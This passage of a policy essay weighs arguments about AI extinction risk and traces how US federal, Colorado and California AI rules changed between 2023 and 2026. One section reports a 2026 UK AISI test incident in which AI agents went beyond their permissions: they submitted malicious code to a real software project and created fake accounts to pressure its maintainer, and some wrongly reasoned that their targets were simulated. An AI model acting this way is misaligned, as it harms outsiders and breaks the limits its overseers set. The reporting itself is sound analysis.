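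They say there are only three known ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. The first is to use past cases, as an insurer does with accidents among similar drivers, but nothing in the past resembles extinction by AI. The second is to use a physical model, as astronomers do to estimate the risk from large asteroids, but no comparable model exists for technological progress and government. The third is personal judgement, and people's judgements differ enormously. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and trained forecasters spent months trying to persuade one another. Their estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 were as follows.

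| Point in the range of estimates | AI experts | Forecasting experts |
|---|---|---|
| 25th percentile | 0.25% | Close to 0% |
| Median | 3% | 0.38% |
| 75th percentile | 12% | 1% |

A policymaker also cannot simply trust the forecaster with the best record. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they forecast, but one never reports a probability below 1%. That forecaster would report a one-in-a-million risk as one in a hundred. Yet it would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another, for the more accurate forecaster to have a 95% chance of scoring better.

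They think this matters because a government should be able to justify restrictions on freedom to the people they burden. They also object to multiplying an unreliable probability by an enormous loss and concluding that preventing extinction must come before everything else. They compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal reward makes it rational to believe in God.

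This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to base a law on a figure like the 4% above, but it does not show that the risk is small. A reader commented under the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary, or that it would probably make the risk worse, as they claim.

In practice, Narayanan and Kapoor are closer to Bengio than the argument suggests. They want policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible, and Bengio wants policies we would not regret. They disagree with him about burdensome restrictions. Bengio would consider withholding the code of the most powerful systems from the public, while Narayanan and Kapoor would first require anyone who wants such limits to justify their risk estimates.

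### What had changed by 2026

In March 2023 Venkatasubramanian treated the feared AI as a hypothetical that had not done anything yet. That was fair at the time, but it is harder to defend after an incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models.

On 28 July 2026 UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers during a test of hacking ability. The institute had run one challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 runs an AI agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations, according to its *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 did so in 9 of its 43 runs, according to the company's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting the code. No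 real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then reran the test in simulated copies (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 often produced unsound reasoning that its targets were part of a simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The problem was particularly prominent in Mythos 5, but models from other companies gave similar results.

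The test conditions made misconduct more likely. AISI had left internet access on and some safety filters off. According to Cyber Daily, it also admitted that it had set up the task incorrectly, with no apparent solution, and that this pushed the models towards more transgressive methods. Using forbidden methods to finish an assigned task also falls far short of planning to seize power.

Venkatasubramanian could reasonably call this another case of people giving a poorly understood system too much freedom, and his measures include oversight and plans for failure. But the incident complicates his first measure, testing systems before deployment, because the attack on outsiders happened during such a test. A testing law would also need to protect the public from tests of the most capable models.

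The other new evidence concerns what AI models can do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a task takes skilled humans if the model completes it half the time. On METR's original set of tasks, the horizon of the leading models doubled every four months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

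Models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff found none useful, Newsroom America reported. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The rate of growth seems more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Work inside companies also looks much messier than the benchmark. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that estimates extrapolated from METR's measure at an 80% success rate are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI observes internally and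 41 times as long as the one Google observes.

This evidence bears more on some of Bengio's four statements than on others. METR's results make A more plausible because models are quickly taking on longer skilled tasks, although finishing long software tasks is still far from general superhuman ability. The AISI incident is relevant to C because it shows that a model can act against outsiders without being told to. Neither finding is much evidence about B, the chance that someone will deliberately order a catastrophe.

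D is the hardest to judge. AISI contained the incident within roughly an hour of discovering it, which is mildly reassuring about defences against the models of 2026. But this doesn't show whether people could stop a system much more capable than they are, and unless we know that, evidence of misconduct and rapid progress does not establish a risk of extinction.

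## Whether the extinction debate displaced rights-based rules

Venkatasubramanian feared that talk of extinction would use up what little attention Congress had for AI. The broader displacement claim is that worry about extinction reduced attention to harms already happening or weakened the rules against them. Supporting this claim requires showing that attention fell or rules weakened, and that the extinction debate was the cause. The cause is much harder to establish, because rules fail for many reasons and there is no way to observe how 2023 would have gone without the open letter and the one-sentence statement.

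### Public attention

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) provides the best evidence on public opinion, from three online survey experiments with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 US participants in February 2024, the second had 1,500 in the US and 1,500 in the UK that May, and the third had 4,800 in the US that June. Three groups each read five news headlines with their opening lines, one group only about existential risk, another only about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third only about benefits. A control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not tone.

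Readers of the extinction headlines rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. But they did not become less worried about immediate harms. Their rating of AI's capability to cause those harms rose on the same scale by 0.18 in the first study and 0.12 in the third, though the 0.12 increase could be chance after correcting for the number of hypotheses.

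One result supports the critics, but the larger third study did not reproduce it. In the second study, the extinction headlines lowered people's rating of how much immediate harms would matter if they happened, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. After correction, the drop just missed the usual standard for significance (p = 0.051). On the same question in the third study, the rating rose by 0.11, which is indistinguishable from no change. Participants consistently thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

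The experiments are good evidence against the idea that frightening people about extinction makes them forget about bias. They are much weaker evidence about Congress, because survey respondents can rate both dangers as serious, while committees have limited time for hearings and must choose between topics. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanise AI, also notes that the experiments leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

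Funding for work on current harms held up in 2023. In August, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years. The foundation's 2021 grant to the group was $570,000 over five years, so the annual amount roughly quadrupled. In November, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on current harms, without giving a timeline. Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" were also higher after the spring of 2023 than in the months between ChatGPT's launch and the extinction warnings.

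Growth in searches and grants does not rule out displacement. ChatGPT raised interest in nearly every AI topic, so both might have grown even more without the extinction debate. Grants may lag the debate, because foundations can take months to change course. Searches and grants also don't measure what legislators do, since a campaign group can double its budget and still fail to get a bill out of committee.

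### Fellows in Congress

Politico's investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, describes fellows working for senators. In 2022 Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for what became the first group of fellows at the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit it had effectively created. By October 2023 it was funding more than a dozen AI fellows, including some at think tanks. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, Schumer's main allies on AI legislation, each had a fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing regime for advanced AI with Senator Josh Hawley, had a fellow who came directly from OpenAI.

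The funder also had ties to the companies Congress might regulate. It gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and one of its senior staff sat on Anthropic's board. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest and said fellows should not work on issues where their funder has a policy interest.

Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, replied that it had played no active role in screening, training or placing the fellows. He added that rules for frontier models would burden rich companies such as OpenAI and give smaller ones an advantage. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the programme pursued no particular policy, did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk and did not direct anyone to a particular office. However, Open Philanthropy had written in an August 2022 document that the fellowship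 would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but that it did not expect a particular worldview. The offices of Blumenthal and Heinrich said the senators made their own decisions, and Young's said its fellow worked mainly on biotechnology.

These placements prove access, and probably some influence over what senators heard, but not that a senator dropped a bill on discrimination. The worry about catastrophe may also have come first, since a senator who already has it has more reason to want a fellow who knows about the subject. A better test would compare offices that took fellows with similar offices that didn't, and count the bills each wrote on present harms before and after the fellows arrived.

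Politico did find direct lobbying on rules for frontier AI. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott of RAND circulated a detailed licensing proposal, which he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staffers of both parties. He later testified to a Senate panel, and Senator Mitt Romney said that such testimony had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". But Congress enacted neither the licensing plan nor a general law on automated decisions, so it did not pass extinction-focused rules in place of rights-based ones.

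Other interests were also competing for their time. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, according to Lazzaro's *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (2023). That is 23 times the initial grant for the fellows, but the comparison is rough because the companies lobbied on much besides AI, and Open Philanthropy gave think tanks far more than it gave Horizon.

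### Federal rules, 2023 to 2026

The executive order on AI that President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023 is evidence that talk of extinction was not crowding out rights. Alarm about extinction was then at its height, yet the order dealt with both concerns. It required developers to report safety tests of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and it assigned agencies work on discrimination, privacy, fraud and lost jobs.

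The White House budget office followed in March 2024 with memorandum M-24-10, its guidance on federal agencies' own use of AI. The memorandum classed AI as "rights-impacting" if its output was a principal basis for decisions that significantly affected someone's civil rights, opportunities or access to critical services, a test close to the Blueprint's. "Safety-impacting" AI covered dangers to life, the environment or critical infrastructure, and mostly meant ordinary physical safety, such as that of medical devices and vehicles. Agencies had to adopt minimum safeguards for both categories by 1 December 2024 or, in general, stop using the systems. The Blueprint came closest to being binding through this memorandum, a year after the extinction warnings.

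President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, ending both the reporting rule for frontier models and the work on discrimination. That April, the budget office replaced its guidance with memorandum M-25-21, which kept testing before use, impact assessments, monitoring, human oversight and appeals for "high-impact" AI, but dropped the separate duties to look for algorithmic discrimination and to offer an opt-out. The same month, Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact, the doctrine from *Griggs* that had drawn Venkatasubramanian into the field.

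The federal government then brought back controls on frontier models without restoring the rights-based rules. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), an executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July.

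The order of events suggests that the extinction debate did not displace rights-based rules. Rights-based rules and rules on extinction risk advanced together under Biden, and Trump cancelled them together. The federal duties on discrimination had been gone for more than a year by the time the government intervened against frontier models. Comparing only 2023 with 2026 leaves out this sequence and makes the change look like displacement.

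### Colorado and California

States went further than Congress, and two of their laws illustrate the two triggers for regulation. Colorado passed its AI Act in May 2024, a year after the extinction statement. It applied to AI that was a "substantial factor" in consequential decisions about people, such as hiring or lending. According to Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026), developers and the businesses using their systems ("deployers") would have had a duty of care to avoid algorithmic discrimination. The law also required impact assessments and risk-management programmes.

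Colorado's AI Act never took effect. On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which the state senate had passed 34 to 1 and the house 57 to 6, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The new law drops the duty of care, the impact assessments and the risk-management programmes. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) describes what remains as transparency, documentation and consumer rights.

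California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, takes the AI model as its starting point. The table compares its enacted text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), with that of Colorado's replacement law, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026).

| | Colorado, SB 26-189 | California, SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Software processes personal data and materially influences a consequential decision | Training used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including later fine-tuning |
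| Who has duties | Developers and deployers | Frontier developers, with most duties only for those whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Harm in view | Losing access to work, schooling, housing, credit, insurance, health care or public benefits, or getting much worse terms | A single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys over $1 billion of property |
| Main duties | Notice, an account of any adverse decision, correction of data, human review | A published safety framework, a report with each new model, risk summaries for the state, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers |
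| Enforcement | Attorney general, who until 2030 must allow 60 days to fix a violation if it can be fixed | Attorney general, through civil penalties |
| Status in December 2026 | Duties begin on 1 January 2027 | In force since January 2026 |

From January 2027, an employer in Colorado that uses software to rank job applicants must tell them beforehand. If it rejects a woman whom the software ranked low, it must describe the software's role to her in plain language within 30 days. She can then ask for the software's name, its developer and the sources of her data, and correct factual errors, but she cannot demand a correction of the score itself. She can also ask for a review by a trained person who can overturn the decision, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

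The new law does not require the employer to compare how many men and women it hires. In Venkatasubramanian's teaching example, every rejected woman could receive an accurate notice without learning that the employer hired men at four times the rate of women. SB 53 would not help her. She could still sue under existing discrimination law, but she would have to discover the pattern first.

Colorado's law also misses some of Venkatasubramanian's best-known cases. It exempts spreadsheets that need human analysis and do not use machine learning, and it does not cover bail decisions, so his example of a spreadsheet that keeps someone in jail would probably fall outside the law on both grounds. An exemption for fraud prevention, including identity verification, could also exclude systems like the one that failed darker-skinned people applying for benefits.

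SB 53 also has large gaps. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. But losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The law therefore did not cover a hacking incident involving OpenAI, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). No California law sets a safety standard that a frontier model must meet before release (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). Developers mostly have to publish a plan and follow it.

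### What became of the six measures

Congress never wrote any of Venkatasubramanian's six measures into a general law on automated decisions. Federal agencies came closest to adopting them, under the 2024 guidance. Colorado's replacement law will apply parts of some of the measures to private companies.

| Measure | Federal agencies under the 2024 guidance | Colorado from 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent testing | Yes, though the independent reviewer could work for the agency | No |
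| Clear governance | Yes, with a chief AI officer in each agency | No |
| Account of harms and plans to reduce them | Yes, in an impact assessment | Partly: developers must tell deployers about known risks |
| Openness about use and reasons | Mostly: public notice, and notice to people after an adverse decision | Yes, in limited form |
| Human alternatives and help | Yes, with an opt-out where practicable | Partly: human review after an adverse outcome |
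| Mandatory reporting | Yes, in a yearly public list of uses | No, only records kept for three years |

Colorado has kept the measures that help individuals after a decision but lost those that would find problems beforehand. That is a serious loss for someone who wanted testing above all. An appeal might have helped one taxpayer contest an audit, but it could not have revealed the racial disparity in IRS audits.

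### Rival explanations

The change of administration explains most of the federal decline. Trump's officials objected to the rights-based rules themselves, and would have done so even if nobody had mentioned extinction. But the change of administration cannot explain everything in Colorado, where Polis, a Democrat, had reservations from the day he signed the 2024 Act. He asked legislators to revise it before it took effect in February 2026. They failed to agree on revisions in their regular 2025 session, and in a special session they agreed only to delay the Act until June 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). A working group convened by the governor then drafted the recommendations that the replacement law was based on.

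The federal government and the AI industry added pressure. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, singling out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop the law, and the Justice Department joined the suit on xAI's side. McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor's enforcement blocked* recounts that a federal magistrate judge blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026. Legislators introduced the replacement bill four days later.

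Musk had signed the 2023 pause letter, so xAI's suit fits the critics' suspicion that people in the industry warn about the distant future while resisting rules for the present. But the suit rested on constitutional claims that any company opposed to the law could have brought, with or without a debate about extinction.

Business groups are still trying to soften the rules that remain. In October 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked Colorado to wait at least twelve months after publishing its final rules before applying them, or else to grant a grace period or phase them in (Crenshaw 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). The Chamber objects to the cost, the timing and duties that it thinks go beyond the statute. Lobbying is a better explanation than displacement, partly because it also weakened frontier rules. According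 to Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, California's SB 53 lost safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied against them, and Newsom vetoed a stronger safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024.

The displacement claim looks strongest in 2026, when frontier rules were spreading as Colorado's rights-based rules shrank. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the frontier laws that New York and Illinois have enacted. In September, California Governor Newsom told state agencies to draw up recommendations on mandatory independent checks and "kill switches" for AI. The state's attorney general and a state senator have since proposed "speed limits" on AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026). Time spent on these measures leaves legislatures less time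 for rules on hiring software.

A simpler explanation for the growth of frontier rules, however, is that legislators may be responding to documented incidents, much as Venkatasubramanian wanted them to respond to documented harms in 2023. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, notes that risks which were hypothetical when SB 53 passed have since been documented, including models exploiting unknown software flaws and gaining unauthorised access to databases.

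California has also been able to pursue both rights-based rules and rules on extinction risk. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) reports that the state's privacy regulations on automated decisions take effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as Colorado's law. They apply only to larger businesses or those that trade heavily in personal data, and only where software substantially replaces human judgement. Within those limits they go further than Colorado's law, generally requiring a business to offer either a way to opt out beforehand or an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision.
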